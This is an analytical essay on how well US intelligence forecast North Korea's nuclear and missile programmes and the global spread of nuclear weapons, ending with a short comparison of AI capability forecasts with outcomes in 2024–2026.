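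Even a correct figure for plutonium would not have shown that North Korea had a bomb. If, to use invented figures, there was an 80 per cent chance that it had removed enough fuel, a 90 per cent chance that it had then separated the plutonium, and a 70 per cent chance that it had then built a working device, the chance of a bomb would be about 50 per cent (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7). An estimate of "better than even" therefore required a good deal of confidence at every step. Deseret News reported that the agencies had no photograph, intercepted message or agent's report of a weapon. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it found the data unpersuasive. Three officials who worked on North Korea policy later called the estimate "precision without accuracy".

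The wording became more definite over the following decade. Nautilus Institute's *Agreed Framework* traces the change from the cautious statements of the 1990s to an estimate of December 2001, in which the agencies wrote that they had concluded by the mid-1990s that North Korea "had produced" one bomb and perhaps a second. A year later the CIA said it had assessed since the early 1990s that North Korea "has" them. A reader in 2002 would not have known from this wording that the original judgement put the odds only slightly above even.

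The 2006 test does not show whether the 1993 judgement was right, because by 2006 North Korea had separated enough plutonium for another four or five bombs. The July 1991 forecast, which implied a device between 1993 and 1996, is also hard to score, because in October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The freeze lasted eight years. Adding those years to the end of the forecast range gives 2004, two years before the test.

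### A hidden reactor and a hidden enrichment plant

While inspectors watched Yongbyon, the American agencies looked for secret work elsewhere. In 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that a large underground site at Kumchang-ri was a copy of the Yongbyon plutonium plants. North Korea let American inspectors in in May 1999, in return for 400,000 tons of food aid. They found no reactor, and the site was unsuitable for one. Froscher suspects that the agency mistook the site for a reactor partly because it was convinced North Korea would cheat.

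The suspicion of cheating was better founded for enriched uranium. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had begun seeking large quantities of centrifuge materials the year before, and was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps "as soon as mid-decade". By April 2004 officials expected the programme to be working by 2007 and to produce enough for up to six bombs a year, according to The Vindicator's *U.S. to raise estimate of suspected weapons*. The essay *Did North Korea Cheat* questioned how much credible evidence supported the accusation.

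In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges at Yongbyon, so the agencies had been right that it was pursuing uranium enrichment. The date they estimated is harder to judge, because the hall was new and no inspector has entered Kangson, near Pyongyang, where analysts suspect there is an older plant.

The 2002 finding on uranium enrichment also helped lead to a plutonium bomb. The United States confronted North Korea over enrichment that October and then stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea announced it was resuming operations at Yongbyon, cut the IAEA's seals, began loading fresh fuel into the reactor and expelled the inspectors. By the end of June 2003 it had separated the plutonium from the fuel it had unloaded in 1994. The agreement was already in trouble, because Congress disliked paying for the oil and the promised reactors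 were late. But the uranium plant was at least two years from full production, and the American response to it removed the limits on plutonium, which North Korea could use within months.

After 2006, North Korea tested nuclear devices in 2009 and 2013, twice in 2016, and in September 2017. The last explosion was by far the largest, and North Korea said it was a hydrogen bomb.

### The fifteen-year judgement

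In November 1995 the American intelligence agencies judged that no country other than the declared nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) would acquire a ballistic missile in the next 15 years that could threaten the 48 contiguous states or Canada. This was the main finding of the CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995), a National Intelligence Estimate declassified in 2024. The finding did not cover Alaska or Hawaii.

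The omission of the two states mattered because North Korea was developing the Taepo Dong-2 missile. The agencies thought it could fly 4,000 to 6,000 kilometres, enough at the upper end to reach parts of Alaska and the far western Hawaiian islands. Their earliest dates for a working missile ranged from 2000 to 2005. They defined an intercontinental missile as one with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, so by their estimates North Korea might have had one within five years.

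The agencies thought North Korea unlikely to build a longer-range missile by 2010. They added that it might have a missile with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 kilometres by then if its programme was more aggressive than they thought likely and progressed faster "than we think is possible", a condition that, taken literally, could not be met.

The Heritage Foundation's *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat* accused the agencies of disregarding Alaska and Hawaii. *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), by the GAO, Congress's investigative agency, found that the main judgement was stated with "100 percent certainty", which the gaps in the intelligence did not justify. Congress also obtained a review from a panel led by former CIA director Robert Gates, which did not fundamentally change the conclusion.

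The main judgement was correct, with more than six years to spare. The GAO's criticism still holds, because one correct forecast does not show that the certainty was justified. The charge of complacency has held up less well, because even this estimate's date for the Taepo Dong-2 was too early. North Korea did not fly the missile until July 2006, when it failed within a minute.

### Five years from a decision

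Republicans in Congress wanted a different estimate. In July 1998, the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, gave them one. It concluded that any country with a well-developed industry based on the Scud, a Soviet short-range missile, could fly an intercontinental missile within about five years of deciding to.

All nine commissioners agreed, although they differed about missile defence. They argued that the new missile states could develop missiles faster because they did not need the accuracy, safety or large numbers that the Americans and Soviets had wanted. The commission said that foreign help, which the agencies had called "a wild card" in 1995, was "a fact". They also thought North Korea had deployed a medium-range missile, the No Dong, long before the US government noticed.

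These were good reasons to doubt the agencies' confidence that they would see a new missile coming many years ahead, but weaker reasons to settle on a figure of five years. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official writing for the Arms Control Association in 2003, objected that the commission had treated the step from a Scud to an intercontinental missile as quick and predictable, although even advanced countries had suffered serious setbacks in mastering multi-stage rockets, long-range guidance and bringing the warhead back through the atmosphere.

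On 31 August 1998, weeks after the commission reported, North Korea launched a three-stage Taepo Dong-1 to try to put a small satellite into orbit. The third stage failed, but American intelligence had not known the rocket had one. In the Heritage Foundation's *The Growing Ballistic Missile Threat*, the host of a recorded event said the ink on the report "was hardly dry" before events began to validate it. At a 1999 U.S. Senate hearing, a Nebraska senator said North Korea was "on the verge of fielding" a missile that could reach his state.

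The launch was weaker evidence for the commission's view than it seemed, because the agencies had also expected a Taepo Dong-1 flight. In 1995, some analysts thought it could come at any time, and others expected it around 1997. Only the third stage surprised them. It showed that North Korea was more ambitious than they had thought, but revealed little about how long the country would take to build a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In 1957, the successful launch of Sputnik similarly led American analysts to expect Soviet missiles too soon.

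### The revised estimate and the score

In September 1999 the National Intelligence Council projected that the United States would "most likely" face an intercontinental missile threat from North Korea by 2015. Most analysts expected North Korea to test the Taepo Dong-2 before the end of 1999, unless it delayed for political reasons. North Korea suspended long-range tests that year. In February 2001 the State Department's intelligence bureau told the Senate that, among the states seeking long-range missiles, only North Korea could threaten American territory that decade, and only if it ended the suspension. In May 2001 North Korea extended the suspension until 2003, according to the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat Through 2015* (2001).

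| Written | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 1995 | No new missile able to reach the 48 states or Canada by 2010 | Correct |
| November 1995 | Taepo Dong-2 ready for use between 2000 and 2005 at the earliest | First flight in July 2006, a failure |
| July 1998 | Intercontinental missile within about five years of a decision | First flight 19 years later; date of decision unknown |
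| September 1999 | Taepo Dong-2 test probably in 1999 | July 2006 |
| September 1999 | Intercontinental missile threat most likely by 2015 | First flight in July 2017 |

North Korea flew its first intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-14, on 4 and 28 July 2017. The first flight suggested that the missile could reach Alaska, and the second that it could reach much of the American mainland.

By these dates the 1999 forecast was about 18 months too early. But the agencies had chosen the first flight test as their milestone, and Thielmann points out that a test of a space rocket could count. In December 2012 North Korea put a satellite into orbit with a rocket that American officials regarded as a version of the Taepo Dong-2. If that launch counts, North Korea reached the milestone three years before the forecast's deadline. The 2017 flights are a better measure of the forecast, because a satellite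 launcher does not have to bring a warhead back through the atmosphere.

The commission's five-year forecast cannot be scored without knowing when North Korea decided to acquire an intercontinental missile. If the five years began when the commission reported, they ended in July 2003. By then, none of the emerging missile states had flown a missile with even half the range of an intercontinental one. The first intercontinental missile flight by any of them came 14 years later. North Korea suspended tests for almost seven years, which could explain about half of the delay.

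The commission thought North Korea was already at work in 1998. A defender of its five-year forecast might instead date the real decision to 2012, after Kim Jong Un came to power and exactly five years before the flight, but counting back from the flight to date the decision would make the forecast correct whenever the flight took place.

The commission seemed vindicated in 1998 and badly wrong in 2003. In 2013, after the leak of an assessment that North Korea could make a nuclear warhead small enough for a missile, the Lexington Institute's *Intelligence Leak Confirms Missile Threat Commission's Predictions* declared that the commission's findings had "stood the test of time remarkably well". North Korea had still not flown an intercontinental missile. The United States had left the treaty that limited missile defences in June 2002, a year before the commission's five-year forecast could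 be judged.

### Why 2017 was a surprise

Early in 2017, according to a New York Times report, officials told President Donald Trump that he would have at least four years to slow or stop North Korea's development of a missile that could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-14, less than six months after he took office. In late July, after that test, the Washington Post reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency now thought North Korea could have a reliable nuclear-armed intercontinental missile in 2018, two years earlier than it had estimated before.

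The main development the forecasters missed was a new engine. Most of North Korea's 2016 tests of another missile, the Musudan, had failed. That was a reasonable basis for expecting slow progress, but a poor guide to how well a different engine would work. On 18 March 2017 North Korea ran a more powerful liquid-fuel engine on a test stand. It flew engines of that type on an intermediate-range missile in May and on the Hwasong-14 in July.

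In 1995 most of the agencies thought propulsion, including engines, was the biggest obstacle to an intercontinental missile, and warned that foreign help could solve such problems quickly. Michael Elleman, a missile specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, argued in August 2017 that the new engine came from a Soviet design and that North Korea had probably obtained it from Ukraine or Russia. American intelligence officials thought North Korea could make such engines itself. If Elleman was right, the 1995 estimate had described the risk well, but nobody had used the warning to estimate a date.

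The New York Times also reported that analysts had assumed North Korea would need about as long to solve its rocket problems as other countries had during the Cold War. Analysts had made the same assumption in 1968 about China's first intercontinental missile, and that time their dates were much too early. Analysts cannot tell from earlier countries' timetables alone whether the next country will be faster or slower.

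The four-year forecast was for a missile that could deliver a nuclear warhead to a city, which is harder than a test flight, so it was not plainly wrong in July 2017. But it gave the president the impression that he had years before the problem became urgent. In November, North Korea flew a larger missile, the Hwasong-15, with enough range to reach anywhere in the United States.

### Was the long-range warning good enough?

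The political scientist Alex Bollfrass defended the agencies in Good Authority early in 2018. His own study of many countries found that underestimates were much more common than overestimates, and he accepted that the agencies had failed to warn of specific tests. But they had warned decades earlier that North Korea would be able to reach the American mainland at about this time. He thought this strategic warning was a better measure of their performance than their failure to follow the programme from quarter to quarter.

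The defence works well for the date in the 1999 estimate, since an error of 18 months is small for a forecast made almost 18 years ahead, but less well for the agencies' record as a whole. In 1995 they had thought a North Korean missile of that range unlikely by 2010, and gave no likely date after that. The 1999 estimate also said the United States would probably face an intercontinental missile from Iran by 2015 and possibly one from Iraq, but neither appeared. It expected the North Korean threat to come from the Taepo Dong-2, but the missile that flew in 2017 had a different engine.

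The long-range forecast could do better than the short-range one because, over 15 years, delays such as the suspension of tests can partly cancel out unexpected advances such as the new engine. Over one year, one such advance can decide the outcome. The two forecasts also inform different decisions. A warning in 1999 was early enough for the United States to develop missile defences, but a president who wanted to bargain with North Korea before its first flight needed to know in January 2017 that only months remained.

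### Solid fuel and re-entry

Since 2017 the questions have been how quickly North Korea could launch its missiles and whether their warheads would survive reentry. Solid-fuel missiles are ready to fire, but crews usually have to fuel liquid-fuel missiles before launch, which gives an enemy time to find them. In 1995 the CIA and other US intelligence agencies doubted that any potentially hostile country would independently develop solid-fuel motors suitable for an intercontinental missile before 2010. North Korea first flew a solid-fuel intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-18, in April 2023 and a larger one, the Hwasong-19, in October 2024.

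The agencies thought a country that could solve the other problems of an intercontinental missile would have "minimal difficulty" with a simple re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects the warhead. They expected North Korea to need no more than five years to make the necessary improvements. It is still not publicly known whether it has succeeded. Through 2025, it had fired all its intercontinental missiles almost straight up, so they came down in the sea nearby. These flights did not fully test the re-entry vehicle, because a warhead fired at the United States would enter the atmosphere at a much shallower angle and spend longer in it.

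The 1995 estimate had noted that North Korea could not test long-range missiles without sending them over Russian, Chinese, Japanese or South Korean territory. China had faced a similar problem and solved it in 1980 by firing a missile into the Pacific. The lack of a full test is a reason to doubt the reliability of North Korea's warheads, but a weak reason to assume they would fail, because North Korea has had years to work on the problem and can test heat shields on the ground.

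Short-range forecasts have since also erred by expecting events too soon. In 2022 American and South Korean officials warned repeatedly that North Korea had finished preparing for a seventh nuclear test and could carry it out at any time. It had not done so by the end of 2025. The officials may have judged North Korea's capability correctly but been unable to tell what Kim intended.

In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that North Korea had ten or fewer intercontinental missiles and could have 50 by 2035. Like the American forecasts of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, this estimate depends on how many missiles the country's leaders choose to build.

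## How often the estimates were wrong, and in which direction

In 1957 the American intelligence agencies began estimating which countries would build nuclear weapons over the next decade. By 2018 the government had declassified 12 of these worldwide assessments, the latest from 1991, and most of them overestimated the number of new nuclear states. Scholars who have checked the accuracy of the wider record still disagree, mainly because they counted different things. Several found that American analysts usually overestimated other countries' progress, but one found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

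### Who was expected to get the bomb

Ten states have built nuclear weapons. Seven of them did so after the first worldwide estimate: France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Many of the forecasts below appear in Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), a history of official and academic attempts to predict the spread of nuclear weapons.

| Written | Source | Forecast | What happened |
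|---|---|---|---|
| June 1957 | Agreed estimate | Canada, France and Sweden could make weapons within ten years; China and Israel would need major foreign help to make even one | France, China and Israel had weapons by June 1967 |
| February 1963 | Robert McNamara, defence secretary | Eight new nuclear powers possible within ten years: Australia, China, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa, Sweden and West Germany | China and Israel within ten years; India and South Africa later |
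| March 1963 | President Kennedy | 15 to 25 new nuclear states possible by the 1970s | At most four by the end of 1979 |
| June 1963 | Agreed estimate | No widespread proliferation within ten years | Correct |
| October 1964 | Agreed estimate | India the only new state likely to build weapons | Israel had weapons by 1967; India tested a device in 1974 |
| January 1965 | Gilpatric panel | If India and Japan built bombs, Egypt, Israel, Pakistan, West Germany and others would follow | Japan, Egypt and West Germany never built one |
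| December 1974 | Agreed estimate | Taiwan would probably have a bomb by the mid-1980s | Taiwan never built one |
| December 1975 | CIA study | Ten countries had the potential and the incentives: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Libya, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea, Spain and Taiwan | Only Pakistan and South Africa built one |

The 1957 estimate was wrong in both directions. The agencies overestimated Sweden and Japan but put China and Israel near the bottom of the list.

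McNamara's list was better than it looks because it graded each country's motive. It rated China's motive high, Israel's moderate to high, West Germany's moderate, and those of the other five low or unclear. Of the eight countries, only China and Israel, the two with the strongest motives, had weapons ten years later. A month after McNamara's list, Kennedy gave the press a much larger number and left out the motives.

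Independent experts were more pessimistic than the agencies. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, named 12 countries that could produce a few plutonium weapons within five years. The British writer Leonard Beaton argued in 1962 that the right incentives could persuade most countries not to build a bomb. He changed his mind after the Chinese test, and in 1966 he named 24 countries that might have weapons by 1995. Of those 24, only Pakistan and South Africa built any, and South Africa had dismantled its bombs by 1993.

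The Chinese test also led President Lyndon Johnson to appoint a panel under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary. In January 1965 the panel reported that if India and Japan built their own bombs in response to China's, it did not believe the spread of nuclear weapons "would or could be stopped there". The intelligence agencies' *Prospects for a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons over the Next Decade* (1964), finished five days after the Chinese test, predicted no widespread proliferation. In December 1964 the CIA told the panel that Israel had probably decided not to build nuclear weapons. The agencies were more accurate than the panel about the number of new nuclear states, but less accurate about Israel.

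After some delay, Johnson followed the panel's advice. His administration put an agreement with the Soviet Union ahead of the shared nuclear force that some European allies wanted. This led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bans further states from developing nuclear weapons. Schneider (2020), in *Predicting nuclear weapons proliferation*, notes that nobody knows why the agencies' milder forecast had so little influence.

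In June 1974, a month after India's nuclear test, a committee of senior American officials warned that as many as ten more states might acquire some nuclear weapons capability. Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, thought further spread was "probably inevitable". This time the intelligence agencies were almost as worried. In their *Special National Intelligence Estimate 4–1–74*, Air Force and Navy intelligence even saw a strong chance that Japan would decide it needed nuclear weapons, perhaps in the early 1980s. Only three more states have built a bomb since then (South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), and North Korea was on none of the lists above.

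### Five attempts to score the record

Yusuf compared six decades of forecasts with events but did not score their accuracy. *Misunderestimation* (2006), by the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, examined American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states that scholars believe tried to build a bomb. Montgomery later gave a count for the 16 cases, which Koch reported in the 2010 magazine article *Weapons grade*. Schneider judged the 12 worldwide assessments one at a time. Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) divided seven of the same assessments, from 1957 to 1966, into separate judgements about what countries intended. Alex Bollfrass, who defended the agencies' long-range warnings about North Korea, compared American, British, and East and West German estimates from the Cold War and summarised the results in Good Authority.

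| Study | What it scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yusuf | Official and expert forecasts, without a numerical score | Mostly too pessimistic, experts more so than agencies |
| Montgomery and Mount | 16 countries, with one verdict for each | 9 overestimates |
| Schneider | 12 worldwide assessments, with one verdict for each | 8 strong overestimates, 3 slight underestimates, 1 balanced |
| Miller | 199 judgements of intent, 1957–1966 | Nearly 80% correct |
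| Bollfrass | Estimates of past, current and future nuclear activity | American and British estimates over 90% correct; underestimates ten times as common since the 1960s |

Schneider counted only firm predictions, such as saying a country "will" or "is likely to" build a bomb, and ignored statements that it "could" or "might". This avoids a weakness in Yusuf's comparison, which includes countries that had the means to build weapons but that analysts thought did not want to. Even so, none of the 12 assessments was right about every country. The two from the 1950s clearly overestimated the number of future nuclear states. Three of the five from the 1960s slightly underestimated it, and from the mid-1970s the agencies again overestimated it.

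Miller found a similar change. A judgement counts as correct if the analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened within the period, or less than even odds and it did not. By this measure the agencies were right 39 per cent of the time in 1957, 56 per cent in 1958 and 92 per cent in 1960, according to Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*. The judgements they made with complete certainty also became more reliable. In 1957 and 1958, 7 out of 15 were correct, compared with 61 out of 66 from 1960 to 1966.

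The appendix also gives separate success rates for predictions that a country would seek nuclear weapons and predictions that it would not, so readers can work out the direction of the errors. In 1957 and 1958 the agencies raised 18 false alarms and missed 4 countries' nuclear ambitions. From 1960 to 1966 they raised 8 false alarms and had 13 misses. The 1960s figures agree well with Schneider's finding that several assessments from that decade were slightly too low, although one study reports a high success rate and the other stresses how often the agencies were wrong.

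### What the studies counted

Schneider treats the estimate of December 1974 as part of the return to alarmism, while Miller, who scored it as an extra check, found 89 per cent of its judgements correct. Both descriptions can be true. Suppose 16 of an estimate's 18 judgements (89 per cent) are right and the other two each wrongly predict a new nuclear state. A government that relied on it would prepare for two nuclear powers that never appeared. If only one other country built a bomb in that time, the estimate would have given three times the true number of new nuclear states.

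The two studies also differ over India. Schneider says that the agencies repeatedly overestimated its programme in the 1960s, but Miller found 15 of their 18 judgements correct. This is probably because Miller asked whether a country was pursuing nuclear weapons, while Schneider gave more weight to whether it built an arsenal. India had tested a device by the end of 1974 but had no arsenal, so a 1964 prediction that it would start a weapons programme within ten years was arguably right, while a prediction that it would have weapons by then was wrong.

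Montgomery and Mount gave one verdict for each country, which hides changes over time. The agencies were slow to accept that North Korea wanted a bomb, so their early estimates would have counted as underestimates. Montgomery counted North Korea as an overestimate in 2010, and told Koch that the American claim of a North Korean uranium enrichment programme looked dubious. North Korea revealed its centrifuge plant that November. If that claim was the main reason for the verdict, the number of overestimates falls from nine to eight, half of the cases.

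Bollfrass's figures are the hardest to compare with the others because they include judgements of what countries were already doing. Most countries are not building a bomb at any given time, so it is easy to be right about them. If three out of 40 countries had secret programmes, an agency that always answered "no programme" would be right 92.5 per cent of the time, and all its mistakes would be underestimates. The American and British scores probably reflect more skill than that, since the continental European services were wrong about half the time, but an agency could be right more than 90 per cent of the time and still miss most of the programmes that mattered.

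Bollfrass also found that analysts did worse on large and complex programmes and on those that relied heavily on imports, even though purchases abroad ought to be easier to trace. They did better where international inspections were strict, because inspectors make secret work harder to hide. Formal commitments also helped. Although analysts did not simply believe a government's promises, they could learn which options it wanted to keep from the restrictions it refused to accept.

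These scores are a poor measure of how accurate the dates were, because Miller and Schneider checked only whether a predicted event happened within the period of the estimate, normally ten years. By that standard, the CIA's 1948 forecast that the first Soviet bomb would probably come in mid-1953 would count as correct, although it was almost four years too late. Yusuf cites a 1989 review in which the CIA did check dates, for 17 Soviet strategic weapon systems that analysts had forecast between 1974 and 1986. At least ten of the 17 entered service later than the analysts had expected. By then the Soviet Union had been deploying such weapons for decades, so these analysts, unlike their predecessors in the 1940s, did not doubt that it could build them.

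The sample is also incomplete. Schneider had only two worldwide assessments from 1976 to 1991 and does not know how many others the agencies wrote. Documents are still emerging. In March 2026, the CIA released further passages of the June 1963 estimate, *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*.

### Capability in place of intent

Schneider argues that the overestimates arose because analysts had little evidence of a government's intentions and relied on its technical capability instead. Between 40 and 50 countries could develop nuclear weapons, but only ten have built any, so this method greatly overestimates how many countries will build them. It also gives dates that are too early, because counting reactors and laboratories leaves out the difficulty of running a successful weapons programme.

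The agencies' own reviewers came to a similar conclusion in the National Intelligence Council's *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1985), where they tried to explain why no other country had openly acquired nuclear weapons since China. According to a passage quoted by Schneider, analysts had found it extremely difficult to specify the political factors that mattered, so they relied on "straight-line projections" of how soon a country could produce enough fissile material. These projections gave the spread of nuclear weapons "an air of technological inevitability".

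In 1974 the agencies admitted that they had "no reliable information" about Taiwan's nuclear plans, but still thought it would probably build a bomb. In 1982 they judged that the only practical use of a plant in Argentina was to make nuclear explosives, but according to Schneider, Argentina never sought them. The focus of the estimates also changed. In 1974 the agencies asked which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. A year later they estimated the earliest dates by which countries could have a nuclear explosive, and by 1982 they were concentrating on the spread of plants that could help make one. Analysts could answer the later questions by following construction work, so they had less reason to study what governments wanted.

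The best evidence for Schneider's explanation is that the estimates improved after 1958. An internal review of that year's estimate called for fuller reporting on the political side of nuclear decisions, and the State Department asked its embassies to provide it. Documents from the National Security Archive show that the economics counsellor in Stockholm already thought the 1958 estimate had exaggerated Sweden's nuclear potential, though the army attaché broadly agreed with it. In 1960 the agencies correctly judged that Sweden and West Germany were unlikely to build a bomb, although both were becoming more capable of doing so.

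Miller tested this change statistically. For countries the agencies had identified as intelligence targets in 1958, the share of correct judgements rose by about 70 percentage points in the 1960s, after allowing for differences such as alliances and type of government. For other countries it rose by only about 14 points. Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their failures.

Several other explanations fit the evidence less well. President Kennedy paid more attention to the spread of nuclear weapons than his predecessor, but the estimates had already improved by 1960, before he took office. The first American spy satellites concentrated on countries such as China, India and Israel, while the estimates improved most for allies in Europe and Japan. The improvement did not come from vaguer wording either. Miller left out 54 judgements that were worded too loosely to test, and these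 were slightly more common in the 1950s than in the 1960s.

Analysts who rely on capability can also underestimate a country when its capability is hidden or they misjudge it, as happened with Israel's plutonium, China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou and Pakistan's centrifuges. The same method could therefore put too many countries on the worldwide lists and still give dates that were too late for some of the countries that built a bomb.

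### Fear of missing a threat

Montgomery and Mount attribute the overestimates mainly to the influence of policy on intelligence. Montgomery's example is North Korea, where American warnings became more serious in the early 2000s as relations between the two governments worsened. The timing suggests political influence, but the CIA also had new evidence that North Korea was buying centrifuge materials. That evidence could have caused both the stronger warnings and the worse relations.

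Analysts may also exaggerate because they expect more blame for missing a weapon than for raising a false alarm. This plausibly explains the inflated estimates of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. It explains the worldwide estimates less well, because analysts had the same incentives in the 1960s, when the agencies had more misses than false alarms. It also doesn't explain why independent experts were more pessimistic than the agencies, since nobody would have blamed a professor for failing to predict a Chinese or Indian bomb. But experts had other incentives. Those who wanted disarmament, for example, could use an alarming forecast to argue for it.

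In *The Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) proposes that officials and experts shared a mistaken view of history. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied the word "proliferation" to nuclear weapons in 1961, borrowing it from biology, where it describes cells that multiply by themselves. Pelopidas argues that the metaphor made the spread of the bomb seem automatic, left out political choice, and encouraged people to remember the countries that surprised them by acquiring weapons but forget those that surprised them by giving up. South Africa surprised intelligence services and experts in 1993 by announcing that it had dismantled its arsenal, and some officials remained suspicious long after inspectors had finished their work.

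This argument is convincing about selective memory, but the word itself cannot have caused the worst errors, because the least accurate estimates that Miller scored date from 1957 and 1958, before Wohlstetter used it. In March 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, was already writing that no country able to make atomic weapons had resisted the temptation. That was doubtful even then, since by Beaton's reckoning Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 and had not done so.

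### Forecasts that changed the outcome

Some forecasts may have looked wrong only because governments acted on them. The Gilpatric report contributed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The warnings after India's test led the United States to organise the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed on common rules for nuclear exports. If these measures stopped countries that would otherwise have built a bomb, the forecasters deserve some credit even though their predictions did not come true.

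Schneider allowed for this possibility and found that the results for the worldwide assessments stayed the same. The dates of the early assessments also support this finding. The 1957 estimate covered the ten years to 1967, a year before the treaty, and the Eisenhower administration, which received that estimate, did relatively little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The promise of American protection may have discouraged West Germany from building a bomb, but the agencies already knew about American alliances when they made their forecasts.

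The argument is stronger for forecasts from the mid-1970s, when the United States was pressing both suppliers and buyers. Such pressure could close one route to a bomb, as it did when France withdrew from the sale of a plutonium plant to Pakistan. But a determined government could find another route, as Pakistan did, so a forecaster cannot assume that every country that stopped would otherwise have succeeded.

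### Slower projects after 1970

In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans counts 17 projects in which a country's leaders clearly committed to producing nuclear weapons. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, six had failed by 2013, three had succeeded after about 17 years, and Iran's was unresolved.

These figures could explain why so many estimates from the 1970s onwards were too early. An analyst who used the average for earlier projects would have expected the later successes about ten years too soon, and also expected bombs from countries that never built one. The mistake was natural because, in 1975, every project that analysts knew had ended had succeeded.

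Hymans attributes the change to management. In most of the early projects, leaders let scientists and engineers make technical decisions. In many of the later ones, rulers interfered in the work and promoted loyal people over competent ones. The countries that failed had higher average incomes when they began, at about $5,500 per person compared with $3,800 for those that succeeded, so money does not explain the difference. Hymans also argues that international controls in the 1970s and 1980s were not strict enough to account for it.

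In 1975 American analysts gave 1980 as the earliest date for a Yugoslav nuclear device. Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, had ordered scientists to produce a bomb, and many of them had trained in leading Western laboratories. But thousands of Yugoslav scientists, engineers and other specialists left for better careers in the West, and some who stayed tried to restrain the programme. Estimates based on a country's trained people and equipment would not have reflected these problems.

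The sharp break in 1970 depends partly on what counts as a project. Montgomery and Mount use a list of 25 states that tried to build a bomb, while Schneider says about 35 took steps towards one. If Hymans had counted the Swedish military's secret weapons research of the 1950s and 1960s, which never led to a bomb, the early projects would no longer have a perfect record. Hymans says the general pattern survives other ways of counting. But the pattern doesn't explain the errors of 1957 and 1958, when analysts mostly overestimated countries that never made a serious attempt.

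### Overconfidence among officials

Another possible cause is that people who work in national security are too sure of their judgements. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements about international affairs were true. When they put the chance at 90 per cent, the statement was true only 57 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent to every question.

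The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement they were given was true. Friedman asked some of them the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and asked others the chance that Islamic State had killed more. The average answers to such a pair of questions should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 pairs they added up to 110 per cent.

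This tendency could lengthen a list of future nuclear states if analysts go through the countries one by one and ask whether each will build a bomb. It could also make a predicted date too late, because an analyst who asks whether a rival will need more than five years may be too ready to agree. Analysts would reduce the problem by estimating the chance that the weapon arrives in each of several periods and checking that the chances add up to 100 per cent.

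Friedman had a randomly chosen group of officials spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). This was a useful gain for so little effort, but the officials who read it still did worse than if they had answered 50 per cent every time.

The officials were answering a survey quickly and alone, whereas agencies draft and debate a National Intelligence Estimate over weeks or months. That process may correct overconfidence or even replace it with too much caution. Friedman cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes's study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were less confident than their accuracy justified. The American agencies' worldwide estimates of 1957 and 1958 also went through a formal process, but more than half of the judgements they made with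 complete certainty were wrong.

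## AI timelines and rivals' AI capabilities, 2023–2026

AI forecasters try to estimate when any developer will achieve a given capability and how long a rival will take to match it. Most forecasters in 2024 and 2025 expected capabilities to arrive later than they did. In 2024, prominent people also said Chinese developers were two or three years behind American ones, which was much too long. Most estimates since then have put the gap at three to nine months.

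After 1945, analysts estimating when a rival would build its first atomic bomb knew that such a bomb would work. AI forecasters are more like the American physicists of 1942, who had to judge both how hard a bomb would be to build and how far another country had got.

### When a capability will exist

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

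| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers (median), December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematics problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
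| Most forecasters | By the end of 2026, AI can do tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability | April 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Most forecasters | No large effect on GDP or employment yet | Correct |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

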